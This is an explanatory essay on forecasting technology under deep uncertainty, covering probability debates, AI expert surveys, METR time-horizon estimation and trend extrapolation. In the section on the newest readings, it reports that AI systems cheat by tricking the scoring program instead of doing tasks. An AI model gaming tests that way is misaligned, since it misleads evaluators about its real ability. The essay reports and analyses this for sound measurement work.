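# How to judge the future of a technology when present evidence says little about it

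## What deep uncertainty is, and whether it allows a forecast at all

Technological forecasting means estimating what a technology will be able to do, what it will cost, and when. Engineers, investors and governments rely on it whenever they commit money years before a result. It draws on statistics, economics, the history of technology and the philosophy of science. Artificial intelligence (AI) has recently made it a subject of public debate. Some researchers expect machines to do most human work within a few years, others expect this to take many decades, and others think nobody can give a useful date.

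All of them lack data from the future. A forecaster can measure the present, look up the past and reason about what connects the two, so any claim about 2040 is an inference from that material. The economist Frank Knight wrote in *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* (1921), his study of why business profits exist, that "we judge the future by the past", and nobody has found another way since.

Sometimes present evidence supports a very strong inference about the future. *Don't Feel Bad If You Can't Predict the Future*, a column in the computing journal Communications of the ACM, gives the motion of the planets as the standard case. Newton's laws held yesterday and will hold tomorrow, so an astronomer can compute where Mars will be decades from now. The number of 30-year-olds ten years from now is nearly as easy to predict, because all of those people are alive today and about twenty years old.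 A statistician counts them, uses mortality tables to subtract the few expected to die, and adjusts for migration. A war could make the figure wrong, but a change in the birth rate could not, because the births have already happened.

The date of an invention can't be forecast on that basis. Researchers at MIT predicted in the 1960s that "computer utilities", forerunners of cloud computing, would be common by the 1980s. They were off by thirty years, according to Communications of the ACM. The computer scientist Alan Kay predicted in the 1970s that personal computers would revolutionise computing, and was off by twenty years. These forecasters were right about what was coming, but they had no present quantity, like a count of twenty-year-olds, that fixed the pace.

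### Deep uncertainty

Knight sorted probabilities by the evidence behind them. Anyone can work out the chances for a fair die from its shape. To find the chance of a house fire, an insurer has to count fires among similar houses. Knight called a third kind "estimates", where there is no valid basis for grouping the case with others. His example is a manufacturer deciding whether to enlarge a factory, a situation with too few others like it to tabulate. Knight reserved "risk" for chances that people can calculate or count, and "uncertainty" for the rest.

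Knight added that the difference between risk and uncertainty is a matter of degree, since no two houses are quite alike and no decision is wholly without parallel. He also noted that the manufacturer still forms a probability, estimating both how the extension will turn out and how far to trust that estimate. Knight thought that when only a single case is at stake, people act the same way whether the odds came from a table or from judgement. So a forecaster facing his kind of uncertainty can still name a probability, but cannot base it on a class of similar cases.

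Keynes (1937), in *The General Theory of Employment*, an article defending his book of the year before, used examples to explain what he meant by uncertainty. Roulette is not uncertain in his sense, life expectancy is only slightly uncertain, and the weather is moderately uncertain. His examples of full uncertainty include the prospect of a European war, the price of copper twenty years ahead, and the obsolescence of a new invention. For these, he wrote, "there is no scientific basis on which to form any calculable probability whatever." But he added that the need to act compels people to behave as if they had calculated the probabilities.

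The modern definition of deep uncertainty comes from *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (Lempert, Popper and Bankes, 2003), by three researchers at the RAND Corporation, an American policy institute. Uncertainty is deep when analysts do not know, or the parties to a decision cannot agree on, the right model of what drives events, the probabilities to put into that model, or how to value the possible outcomes. Only the model and the probabilities matter for a forecast, because the value of outcomes depends on what people want, not on what will happen. The book responds to deep uncertainty with robust decision-making, a search for policies that do tolerably well across many possible futures.

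Their definition includes disagreement as well as ignorance, and AI easily qualifies on the basis of disagreement. Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, examined the arguments of people who expect AI to transform society and of people who doubt it. They traced the disagreement to three questions: whether intelligence can exist outside biology, how far ahead it makes sense to predict, and what path technology follows over the long run. They studied the published arguments of prominent participants, so their work doesn't show how many researchers reason this way, and they grant that experts also dispute technical matters such as whether present methods will keep scaling. But better measurements of today's systems may not settle a disagreement about technology's long-run path, because the two sides disagree about which model of technological change is right.

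### The terms of a forecast

A careful forecast of when something will happen gives probabilities for many dates. Suppose a forecaster gives the first human landing on Mars a 10% chance of happening by 2035, 50% by 2050 and 90% by 2100. With the years in between filled in, these figures form a probability distribution over dates. Its median is the 50% date, 2050. Her 80% interval runs from 2035 to 2100, with 10% of her probability before it and 10% after, and the later 10% includes the chance that nobody ever lands. Quoting only her median omits most of this information. Another forecaster could have the same median but an 80% interval of 2045 to 2055, which is a much more confident view.

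A forecaster is well calibrated when events happen about as often as her stated probabilities imply. If she has said "70%" on a hundred occasions, the event should have happened on about seventy of them. Calibration alone doesn't make forecasts useful. In a town where it rains on half of all days, a forecaster who says 50% every morning is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone tell which days will be wet.

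The log score distinguishes a forecaster who says 50% every morning from a better one, even when both forecasters' figures match the observed frequencies. It is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what actually happened, so lower is better. If an event happens, a forecast of 90% scores 0.11, a forecast of 10% scores 2.30, and a forecast of 0% scores infinity. The forecaster who always says 50% averages 0.69, while one who says 90% on half of the mornings and 10% on the others averages 0.33.

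A base rate is how often something happened in a reference class, which is the set of past cases the forecaster chose as comparable. If 40 of the 1,000 drivers insured in a city had an accident last year, the base rate for that class is 4%. An insurer who also knows a driver's age and car can choose a narrower class and get a different rate. No rule determines which class is right, and this is a serious problem only when the candidate classes give very different rates.

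### Karl Popper's argument against predicting knowledge

The philosopher Karl Popper (no relation is implied by the Popper at RAND) offered what he took to be a refutation of long-range forecasting as such. His target was "historicism", his name for the belief that history follows laws from which a scientist could read off its future course. The argument, published in 1957 in *The Poverty of Historicism*, is short:

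1. The growth of human knowledge strongly influences the course of history.
2. No rational or scientific method can predict the future growth of scientific knowledge.
3. Therefore nobody can predict the future course of history.

The argument depends on its middle step. Popper thought this step convincing in itself, and *Can we predict the future course of history?*, an online essay on the argument, quotes his reason: "we cannot anticipate today what we shall know only tomorrow." An article on Mises Wire, an economics site, explains that predicting future knowledge is contradictory, because anyone who could predict it would already have it, and it would not be future knowledge. For example, a person who in 1957 had a full and correct idea of the internet, including how it worked, would already have made much of the discovery.

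Popper's second step is hard to fault as a claim about the content of discoveries, since nobody can write out next decade's proof today without already having it. But it does not rule out forecasting how much people will discover, how fast or by when, because such a forecast can be made without knowing the discovery itself. A mathematician can give an open conjecture a 60% chance of being proved by 2040 without having a proof. A patent office can estimate how many applications will arrive next year without being able to describe any of the inventions, and an insurer can estimate fairly well how many houses will burn without knowing which ones. A good deal of technical progress also consists of building known things more cheaply, which requires no unforeseeable idea.

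Part of his point still holds after the correction. If a technology depends on ideas that nobody has had yet, a forecaster cannot list them, so she cannot count how many remain or say how hard each will be. This makes the technology's arrival date uncertain too, which is a reason to give a wide interval.

People have tried to predict when a technological change will come without predicting what it will consist of. Fisher and Severini recount that the computer scientist and novelist Vernor Vinge held in 1983 that one could be surer that a technological "singularity" (a runaway transformation caused by superhuman machines) was coming than of the technical process that would produce it. In 1909 the historian Henry Adams reasoned from the doubling rate of coal extraction that progress would resemble "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 or sooner. Adams's forecast was coherent but wrong, and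 his readers could have found a warning only by looking at his evidence, which was a curve of coal extraction.

### Whether to state a probability

A dated forecast is therefore possible, but people disagree about whether anyone should put a percentage on one. A recent dispute concerned the probability that AI will cause human extinction. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue that governments should not use such figures to make decisions. They say a forecaster can convince a sceptic only by appealing to past cases, a theory or personal judgement, and they think all three fail for extinction from AI.

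Past cases can't support a forecast without a reference class, a set of events similar enough to the one being forecast. Narayanan and Kapoor describe how this similarity varies. Past tosses of a coin are an excellent guide to future ones. An estimate of car accident risk might shift by about 20% depending on the data chosen, which an insurer can tolerate. Politics is harder, as they show with an example from Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who studies forecasting. In 2015 no country had ever left the euro, but a forecaster could treat a Greek exit as a failed negotiation, a withdrawal from an international agreement or a forced change of currency, and each class has its own base rate. For human extinction caused by AI, people have proposed animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents with mass deaths as reference classes. Narayanan and Kapoor object that none of these bears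 on whether anyone will build a superintelligent machine or lose control of it.

Theory can sometimes make up for a lack of past cases. Nobody has recorded an asteroid impact large enough to end civilisation, but astronomers have records of thousands of small impacts and a regular relation between size and frequency, which they can extend to large ones. Researchers can also use physics and data from nuclear tests to work out how large an impact would raise enough dust to ruin world agriculture. AI has no counterpart to the relation between size and frequency. People who try to derive one usually assume that a machine as capable as a person needs about as much computation as a brain, and then assume a figure for the brain. Even if both assumptions were correct, they would not show whether people could control such a machine.

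That leaves judgement, and judgements are far apart. In late 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament lasting months in which AI experts and superforecasters estimated extinction risks and tried to persuade one another. Narayanan and Kapoor report these figures for extinction caused by AI by 2100:

| | 25th percentile | Median | 75th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts | 0.25% | 3% | 12% |
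| Superforecasters | close to 0% | 0.38% | 1% |

They stress that a high expert estimate and a low superforecaster estimate differ by a factor of at least 100. The medians differ by a factor of eight, which is still too much for anyone who has to weigh costs against benefits. The written rationales trouble them more than the spread does, because the participants had almost no quantitative models and few changed their minds.

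Narayanan and Kapoor calculate that track records cannot show which forecasters to believe about small risks, because a habit of exaggerating such risks is empirically undetectable. Their example has two forecasters who answer separate sets of questions, with true probabilities spread evenly from 0 to 1. One always reports the true probability. The other does too, except that she reports 1% whenever the true probability is lower. This affects one question in a hundred, and on those her expected loss in log score is of the order of 0.01, so the average gap between the two forecasters is around 0.0001. A gap that small is hard to distinguish from chance. A single score has a variance of about 0.1, so the average over N questions has a standard deviation of √(0.1/N), and N has to reach something like a hundred million before the better forecaster reliably scores higher. With the Brier score,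 which uses the squared error instead of a logarithm, N has to reach about a trillion.

That conclusion depends on how the test is set up. If both forecasters answer the same questions, most of the luck cancels out, and the same assumptions require roughly a hundred thousand questions. If the questions are all long shots with true chances below 1%, about a thousand are enough. Gross exaggeration can be detected with even fewer. If someone gives a 1% chance to each of 500 independent disasters, and those chances are correct, the probability that none of them happens is less than 1 in 100. So an organiser could catch people who overrate ordinary long shots. But no test shows whether skill on ordinary long shots carries over to forecasting human extinction, so the objection still applies to extinction forecasts.

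The blogger Scott Alexander (2024) argues in *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities* that forecasters should state numbers anyway. A space agency's expert may call a Mars landing by 2050 "very unlikely", but the same words also describe a landing on Pluto by 2050 or a trip to the Andromeda galaxy, which are far less likely. People who would act differently on a 5% chance and a 25% chance need to know which one she means, and a percentage is the plainest way to tell them. Banning percentages would make her opinion vaguer without making it any better founded.

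His argument from performance is stronger. Samotsvety, a team of successful forecasters, might give a 17% chance that a president will be impeached, which is a unique event. But if things to which the team gives 17% happen about 17% of the time, an oil trader who uses the team's figure will do better over the years than one who adds five points to it or picks a figure at random. So a one-off event can have a meaningful probability. Knight saw in 1921 that when a situation has no parallel, one can still form a class out of the same person's judgements in other situations. However, a team's record supports a new forecast only to the extent that the new question resembles the old ones, and a record on impeachments and elections is weak evidence of how well the team can forecast machines that do not exist yet.

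Alexander also denies that a probability must show how much the person giving it knows. He argues that a fair coin, a coin biased in an unknown direction, and an unidentified process whose outcomes a stranger has sorted into "heads" and "tails" all deserve 50%, and that anyone who wants to know what the figure is based on can ask. He is right about a single bet placed now. He goes too far when he adds that a person with no knowledge of whether AI could destroy the world should say 50%. A podcast episode made in reply, *69 contra scott alexander on probability*, calls this idea insane. One problem is that the probability then depends on how the question is phrased. If someone totally ignorant of when something will happen is asked whether it will come before or after 2050, they would give "before" one half. If the same future is divided into before 2050, 2050 to 2100, and after 2100, they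 would give "before 2050" one third. Alexander then argues, more soundly, that people do know some things, such as that most technologies have not destroyed the world, and should start from those.

Some of Karl Popper's followers would stop using probabilities altogether. *Critical Rationalism and Bayesian Epistemology* proposes that people think up possible actions, criticise them, and take whichever one best survives. This is a reasonable way to discuss options, but anyone criticising a proposed sea wall will soon want to know how likely a flood is, which again calls for a probability.

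Narayanan and Kapoor are closer to Alexander in principle than the titles of their essays suggest. They say they largely agree with him that unique events can have probabilities, and he concedes that figures about AI are "more lightly held" than figures about Mars or impeachment. The two sides disagree about what a listener may do with the number. Alexander has shown that a number is a clear way to report a belief, and a useful one when the forecaster has a relevant record. Narayanan and Kapoor have shown that forecasters have no such record for AI extinction, and that a government which restricts people's freedom owes them reasons that a percentage does not supply. They have not shown that the risk is small, since they chose to examine only the reasons why estimates might be too high. They did so because they think the burden of proof falls on those who want restrictions. One reader objected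 beneath their essay that if nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can be confident, as Narayanan and Kapoor are, that restricting AI development would probably increase it.

Narayanan and Kapoor's scepticism does not extend to most forecasts of technology. They accept forecasts of AI milestones, such as scores on a capability test or effects on the economy, because such events happen often enough for a forecaster to build a record that others can check. They do worry that the wording of a question about milestones may determine the answer before any forecasting begins.

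## Stating the question and measuring the present

Their worry about wording is justified. The clearest evidence comes from AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, which has surveyed researchers who publish at leading AI conferences since 2016. It asks them when machines will overtake human workers, and words the question in two ways.

In AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, some respondents say when they expect "high-level machine intelligence", which means that unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. They are told to consider whether this is feasible, not whether anyone adopts it, and to ignore tasks where being human is an advantage, such as sitting on a jury. Other respondents say when they expect "full automation of labor", which means that machines could take over every occupation. The table gives the year by which each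 event has a 50% chance of happening, according to the pooled answers.

| Survey taken in | Respondents | Every task | Every occupation | Gap in years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 738 | 2059 | 2164 | 105 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 |
| 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 |

The newest edition, AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, came out in September 2026, but the researchers had answered in December 2024. *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian business site Portfolio, gives both dates.

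Taken literally, the definitions rule out this gap. An occupation consists of tasks, so machines that do every task better and more cheaply can also do every occupation, and the date for occupations should be no later than the date for tasks. AI Impacts gave people random subsets of its questions, so those asked about tasks and those asked about occupations should hold much the same views. With samples this large, chance is unlikely to explain a difference of decades.

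The blogger thezvi, in *AI Impacts Survey*, asked what the researchers thought the years in between would look like. By their forecasts, machines would do everything better than people, including AI research, and the world would then wait generations to make full use of that ability. According to Portfolio, the survey team can't fully explain the gap, though they think the different definitions and ways of asking may contribute. This is only a guess, but people who hear "every occupation" may run through particular jobs and stop at the hardest one, while "every task" brings no particular job to mind.

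Even specialists can misstate a survey's definitions. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, cites the 69-year gap as an example of how framing changes answers, but it describes high-level machine intelligence as the ability to do most human professions as well as a typical human. That is a much lower bar than AI Impacts set. It makes the gap look reasonable, since machines could easily manage most professions long before they managed all of them, but this explanation doesn't work under the definition that respondents read.

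A question that people interpret inconsistently can still measure change if its wording stays the same. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) used nearly the same questions as the 2016 and 2022 editions. The forecast date for machines being able to do every task fell from 2061 in the 2016 survey to 2047 in the 2023 survey. New wording can't account for most of that fall, but a change in who answered could. AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses for the 2023 edition and got replies from about 10%. It thinks researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less at the conferences it samples from.

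Wording doesn't always matter this much. In 2023 AI Impacts asked about human extinction or a similarly bad outcome in four ways. The median answer was 5% for three of the versions and 10% for the other, according to its *FAQ*. A policymaker could work with estimates that differ by a factor of two, though the difference is not trivial. The only way to find out whether answers to a particular question depend heavily on its wording is to ask it in more than one way.

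### Refutable predictions and vague thresholds

Many predictions about AI are too vague to be proven wrong. Carlini (2024), in *You should forecast the future of AI*, observes that people with confident opinions tend to say "AIs can never reason" rather than that an AI will never beat a human at Go, because the claim about Go can be refuted. Optimists likewise say that AIs will be as smart as PhDs, but not that an AI will pass the PhD qualifying exam at Berkeley.

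Carlini, a computer scientist, wrote roughly 30 forecasting questions to replace arguments such as whether machines "really reason." Half ask for the probability of an event, and half ask for a range that the forecaster is 90% sure will contain the answer. He offered to email participants every January from 2026 to 2030 to tell them how they were doing. Someone who gives fifteen such ranges should miss once or twice. If she misses eight times, she learns that she is overconfident, which those arguments would not have shown her.

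The AI Impacts surveys also contain questions of this kind. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), a paper on the 2023 survey, reports a pooled forecast of at least a 50% chance that an AI system will be able to build a payment-processing website from scratch on its own by 2028. Readers will be able to check this forecast in a way they can't check one about "every task".

The philosopher Toby Ord defends vaguer terms with an analogy to hikers looking up at a mountain that rises through the clouds. They plan to rope themselves together inside the cloud, where they won't see far, and they pack cameras for the view above it. As they climb, haze thickens so gradually that nobody can name the step at which they entered the cloud. The idea of being inside it still made sense, and it was most useful on the ground, when they were planning. Ord compares artificial general intelligence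 (AGI, roughly a machine as capable as a person across most intellectual work) to the cloud, and superintelligence to the air above it.

The threshold in his own forecasts is "transformative AI", which he loosely describes as AI that could take over from humanity if its goals were wrong, has made half of all people permanently unemployable, or has doubled the rate of technological progress. One reader objected that these milestones differ a good deal and that each is vague. Nobody knows how to establish that an AI *could* take over, or how to tell permanently unemployable people from unemployed ones. People would argue for years about whether the threshold had been crossed, as they already do with AGI.

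A recent poll supports the objection. In October 2026, Cybernews, an online publication, questioned 103 AI researchers and defined AGI for them as a system that does a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained human, including tasks outside its training. According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, a report on a Romanian technology site, 22.3% said that AGI already exists and 24.3% expected it within two years. The poll is too small to show what the whole field thinks, but these researchers disagreed about whether AGI exists even though they had the same definition and could look at the same systems. Two of them who had bet in 2024 on whether AGI would arrive by 2026 could now disagree about who had won.

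Ord accepted that his milestones are vague but replied that no precise one would serve the same purpose. He wants to know the deadline for making AI safe or pausing its development. If he asked instead when AI could replace 99% of today's fully remote jobs, he would still need to forecast how that date relates to his deadline. He would also have to work out how hard the last few jobs are to automate, and some of those may stay with humans only because the law requires a responsible person or because clients like dealing with a human. Those jobs could push the date back by years without having any bearing on the danger.

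Carlini and Ord are both right, because they use forecasts for different purposes. Carlini wants to find out who forecasts well, and a vague question is useless for that. Ord wants to plan, so vagueness matters to him only if it is large relative to the rest of the uncertainty. Suppose people would disagree by five years about when a threshold was crossed. That hardly affects a forecast whose 80% interval is fifty years wide, but it ruins one whose interval is four years wide. A vague threshold therefore becomes less useful as people expect it sooner, and anyone who says "AGI within three years" needs to define AGI much more exactly than someone who says "this century".

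A forecaster can approach a vague idea by asking several precise questions about it. *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI*, an essay by a member of the forecasting team Samotsvety, recommends having each question capture part of the idea and combining the answers in a summary index. It acknowledges that this takes more work, that the questions can be dull to forecast, and that an idea like "disempowering humanity" remains ambiguous even so.

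Wording a question precisely is also harder than it looks. The amount of computation that a dollar buys, for example, depends on which operations are counted and how. Chips do more operations per second at 8-bit precision than at 64-bit, and engineers can count a multiplication followed by an addition as one operation or two. The amount spent can also be unclear, as when a start-up raises a billion dollars from Nvidia and Microsoft and pays it back to them for chips and data centres. The share of labour that machines have automated is hard to measure because the work itself can change. If a restaurant owner designs a new menu that suits machines instead of automating the old kitchen, it is unclear what share of the old work machines have automated.

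### How METR computes a time horizon

Answering a well-worded question also requires a measurement of the present. For AI, the most cited one is the time horizon, which comes from METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley. METR's horizon for GPT-4 is about four minutes, which means that GPT-4 succeeds about half the time on software tasks that take a skilled person four minutes. METR does not count how long the AI itself takes.

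Nguyen and Fithian (2026) describe the procedure in detail in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*. METR has 228 tasks, most of them related to software engineering, each with written instructions and a program that scores the result. It pays software engineers to attempt the tasks and times each attempt, typically about four per task. The task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times, so successes in one hour and in four hours give a length of two hours. For 29% of the tasks, METR had no usable timings and used an expert's estimate instead. Each AI then attempts each task on its own, usually several times, and the same program scores the attempts.

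METR next fits a curve that relates an AI's chance of success, p, to the task's length in human time, t:

log(p / (1 − p)) = α − β log₂ t

The left side is the log-odds of success, which is zero when success and failure are equally likely. A higher α means a more capable AI, and β is how much the log-odds fall each time the task length doubles. Setting the left side to zero gives a 50% horizon of 2 to the power α/β. For example, an invented AI with α = 6 and β = 1, with t measured in minutes, has a 50% horizon of 2⁶, or 64 minutes. It has a 27% chance of success on a task twice as long, and an 80% chance on a task of about 25 minutes. The 80% horizon is therefore more useful to someone who needs reliable work, and METR can calculate it from the same curve.

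### How uncertain the newest reading is

For the newest AIs, the largest uncertainty comes from deciding what counts as a success. An AI can cheat, for example by tricking the scoring program instead of doing the task as intended. In June, METR (2026) estimated the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at 11.3 hours, about 71 hours or over 270 hours, depending on how it counted the runs with cheating. METR did not regard these figures as robust. The highest is more than 20 times the lowest, which would equal about a year and a half of progress if horizons doubled every four months.

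The three figures measure different things, so no statistical method can choose among them. An employer who wants to hand over a job will count a run with cheating as a failure, which favours the low figure. Someone worried about what the AI could do if it tried may think that figure is too low, since an AI that cheated might also have been able to do the task properly. The higher figures, 71 and 270 hours, are also less certain because they come from extending the fitted curve to task lengths at which nobody has tested any AI. METR's longest tasks take a person about 30 hours.

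The choice of curve has mattered less. METR examined its own method in *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (March 2026). A correction that month lowered the horizons of recent AIs by up to 20%, enough to turn a five-hour horizon into a four-hour one.

Nguyen and Fithian, statisticians at Berkeley, went further and refitted the data for 26 AIs. METR's formula assumes that every doubling of human time makes a task harder for AIs by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian's main alternative drops this assumption and gives every task a hidden difficulty with three parts: a smooth function of human time that can rise steeply or slowly, an amount that related tasks share, and an amount specific to the task. It also accounts for the tendency of an AI's repeated runs at one task to have similar results. All of an AI's runs at a task have the same result 83% of the time, compared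 with about 60% if the runs were independent. A researcher therefore learns much less from ten runs at one task than from one run at each of ten tasks.

They tested the model by fitting it to four fifths of the task families and predicting results on the rest. It did better than METR's approach on all twelve of their accuracy measures, though for most individual AIs the improvement was too small to distinguish from chance. The difficulty curve was nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes and close to METR's straight line elsewhere. Tasks that take a person 2 minutes are therefore about as hard for an AI as tasks that take 30 minutes, and increasing an AI's horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than increasing it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

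The new estimates differ most from METR's for AIs with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, many of them from the GPT-4 era, and some fall outside METR's 95% confidence intervals. For the strongest AIs, the old and new curves are nearly the same. The reanalysis therefore changes the estimates for earlier AIs more than those for current ones. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute that horizons have grown exponentially.

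They have more serious doubts about what the number means. Their model also gives each AI a general ability score that does not involve hours. After rescaling, these scores match METR's published horizons almost perfectly (R² = 0.996), and more closely than their own horizon estimates do. METR's chart may therefore rank ability well but have a somewhat misleading label on its axis. A reader can trust it to show that one AI is well ahead of another, but should be more careful about concluding that the better one can do a given number of hours of work.

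Their checks also leave much of the validity question open, because they assume that METR's tasks represent real work, that a single number captures how hard a task is, and that human time means the same thing from one task to the next. Outside software, the link between human time and AI success can be weak. They cite METR's own finding of a low correlation on video-understanding tasks, and another team's similar result across a broad range of economically relevant work. A 12-hour horizon on METR's tasks is therefore poor evidence that an AI could do 12 hours of a lawyer's or a nurse's work. They add that even if METR builds much longer tasks, difficulty may not keep rising with length as it has so far.

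### One AI, two scores on the same day

A test result also depends on the harness, the software that passes the AI its observations, carries out its actions and manages what it can remember. ARC-AGI-3 is a test built from interactive environments, all of which people can solve. On 3 September, the ARC Prize Foundation (2026) published two scores for GPT-6 Astra in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The AI scored 62.7% with a standard harness that works the same way for every company's AI, and 99.9% with a harness that uses OpenAI's own features for managing the AI's memory.

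Both scores are valid. The lower one is the right figure for comparing GPT-6 Astra with its rivals, and the foundation uses it that way. The higher one is closer to what a customer with OpenAI's tools might get. But a forecaster who had asked "Will any AI score 95% on ARC-AGI-3 by the end of 2026?" would have got a different answer on the same day depending on which score they used. Someone who charted 62.7% one month and 99.9% the next would mistake the difference between the two measurements for a large gain in ability.

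### A checklist

Before forecasting, it is worth checking that the question passes these tests:

- It names an event that an outsider can verify, the source that will settle it, and what happens if that source stops publishing.
- People who disagree about AI get the same answer when they apply it to a system that already exists.
- A reworded version gets a similar forecast. If it doesn't, the forecaster reports both.
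- The answer will arrive while it can still change a decision. "Will AI permanently disempower humanity?" fails this test.
- The forecast won't spoil its own test. If a high estimate of some risk leads people to prevent the disaster, the estimate will look wrong even if it was right.

A measurement of the present is fit to forecast from if:

- the tester describes the harness, the number of runs and the rule for cheating;
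- the uncertainty covers other reasonable ways of counting as well as statistical error;
- the reading lies within the range of tasks that people have actually timed;
- equal steps on the scale mean about the same thing everywhere, or the user knows where they don't;
- someone has checked that the score predicts performance on the work that the forecast is about.

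## Extending a trend, and knowing when it will not bear the weight

Once a forecaster has a clear question and a sound measurement, the simplest forecast is that the present trend will continue. METR's time horizons have grown roughly exponentially since 2019. On a chart where each step up the axis is a doubling, they lie close to a straight line, which is easy to extend to 2030. Exponential growth always ends, but knowing this helps only a forecaster who can tell when, and that becomes clear from past data much later than most people expect.

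### Why early data cannot reveal a ceiling

A quantity grows exponentially if it multiplies by the same factor in every period of equal length. Some quantities start out this way and then approach a limit. In an epidemic, cases double and double again until the virus begins to run out of people to infect. The standard description of such growth is the logistic curve, an S-shaped curve also called a sigmoid:

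L(t) = C / (1 + e^(−r(t − t₀)))

Here C is the ceiling, r is the early growth rate and t₀ is the inflection point, the date when the curve reaches half of the ceiling. The monthly gain increases until that date and shrinks afterward.

Long before t₀, the exponential term in the denominator is far larger than 1, so the curve almost coincides with a pure exponential:

E(t) = C · e^(r(t − t₀))

Dividing the first formula by the second shows how far apart they are:

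L/E = 1 / (1 + e^(r(t − t₀))) = 1 − L/C

The logistic curve therefore falls short of the matching exponential by exactly the fraction of the ceiling it has already reached. It is 1% below the exponential at 1% of the ceiling, and 20% below at 20%. The last column of the table counts doublings of the exponential.

| Share of ceiling reached | Exponential's value, as a share of the ceiling | Shortfall | Doublings since the 1% point |
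|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.01% | 1% | 0 |
| 5% | 5.3% | 5% | 2.4 |
| 10% | 11.1% | 10% | 3.5 |
| 20% | 25% | 20% | 4.6 |
| 50% | 100% | 50% | 6.6 |
| 90% | 900% | 90% | 9.8 |

Suppose measurements of the quantity are typically off by 20%. The ceiling's effect on growth then can't be distinguished from measurement error until the quantity reaches about a fifth of the ceiling, 4.6 doublings after it was at 1% of the ceiling. If the quantity doubles every four months, the data will look exponential for that year and a half. By then the quantity can grow only fivefold more before reaching the ceiling, which would take another nine months if growth stayed exponential.

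Very different futures can also look the same at the start. An AI with a time horizon of one hour could be on a curve with a ceiling of either 100 hours or 10,000 hours. The first ceiling would lower today's reading by 1% and the second by 0.01%. Nobody can measure a time horizon precisely enough to tell which ceiling applies.

Taking more readings helps because random errors average out. But the forecaster has to estimate the growth rate from the same readings, and a slightly slower exponential can account for much of an early shortfall. Tracking the growth rate directly doesn't solve this problem. On a logistic curve the growth rate is r(1 − L/C), where r is the initial rate, L is the current level and C is the ceiling, so when the quantity reaches 20% of its ceiling, a doubling time of four months has lengthened only to five.

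By this arithmetic, a straight line on METR's chart is no evidence of whether the ceiling for AI is near or far. Anyone who argues for either view needs a reason from outside the chart.

### A logistic curve fitted to METR's data

In February, three University of Pennsylvania researchers argued in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2026) that METR's data support a plateau about as well as continued exponential growth. They fitted a logistic curve to the 50% horizons of the 15 AIs that METR had classed as the best of their time, from GPT-2 in 2019 to GPT-5.1 Codex Max in November 2025. In the best fit, the inflection point, after which growth slows, was 6 June 2025, eight months before they published. METR had also fitted a logistic curve, but its inflection point was far in the future.

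Ge and colleagues reported a mean squared error of 27 for their logistic curve and 340 for METR's exponential, which correspond to typical misses of about 5 and 18 minutes. Most of the logistic curve's apparent advantage comes from the way they scored the two curves.

Ge and colleagues fitted their curve on the raw scale, in minutes, and compared it with METR's exponential on that scale. METR had fitted its exponential on a logarithmic scale, so that it would get the ratios right across all the years. Suppose a curve predicts 8 minutes for an AI with a measured horizon of 4, and 147 minutes for an AI with a measured horizon of 137. The first prediction is off by a factor of two and adds 16 to the sum of squared errors on the raw scale. The second is off by only 7% but adds 100, whereas on a logarithmic scale the first error counts about a hundred times as much as the second. Comparing curves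 on the raw scale therefore favours whichever one passes closest to the few largest values, nearly all of which came from AIs released in 2025.

The logistic curve also has three adjustable parameters, one more than the exponential. With a very high ceiling, it is practically an exponential, so if both are fitted in the same way, the best logistic curve will always fit at least about as well as the best exponential. It was therefore almost certain to have a lower error on the data used for fitting, whichever curve AI progress actually follows.

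Ge and colleagues also built a more flexible exponential model that can take almost exactly the shape of METR's curve, so it could have scored about 340 or better. It scored 2,875 because they fitted it to the AIs' successes and failures on individual tasks instead of to the horizons in minutes. The fitting method alone can therefore change this score eightfold, with no difference in how well exponential growth describes AI.

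They acknowledged most of this. They wrote that the comparison "is not fair", that they had too few AIs to test any curve on fresh data, and that they were not trying to make a rigorous forecast of their own. They also called continued exponential growth plausible. Elsewhere they concluded more boldly that growth is flattening or possibly linear. Their evidence supports the more modest claim that 15 readings cannot rule out a plateau.

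Their second model is more interesting because it includes a reason for the bend. It treats an AI's ability as the product of two technologies, each with its own logistic curve: the base system and "reasoning", the practice of training an AI to work through a problem in steps before it answers, which OpenAI introduced in September 2024. The fitted inflection is 21 November 2024 for the base system and 6 June 2026 for reasoning. Ge and colleagues proved that a product of several such curves, evenly spaced in time, keeps rising steeply until the last one passes its inflection, then flattens. A long exponential trend may therefore consist of separate technologies that happened to arrive in time to replace one another. The model assumes that no new technology will follow reasoning, and Ge and colleagues left it to people who know the field to judge whether one will.

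### What the later readings refute

A logistic curve's ceiling is twice its height at the inflection point, so METR's readings from mid-2025 can be used to estimate roughly where the simple curve would level off. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), a LessWrong thread, lists three: 1 hour 32 minutes for OpenAI's o3, 1 hour 50 minutes for Grok 4 and 2 hours 17 minutes for GPT-5. o3 and Grok 4 came out on either side of the inflection point, 6 June, which suggests a height of about 1 hour 40 minutes at that point and a ceiling of about 3.3 hours. This ceiling is an estimate from those two readings, not a figure that Ge and colleagues gave.

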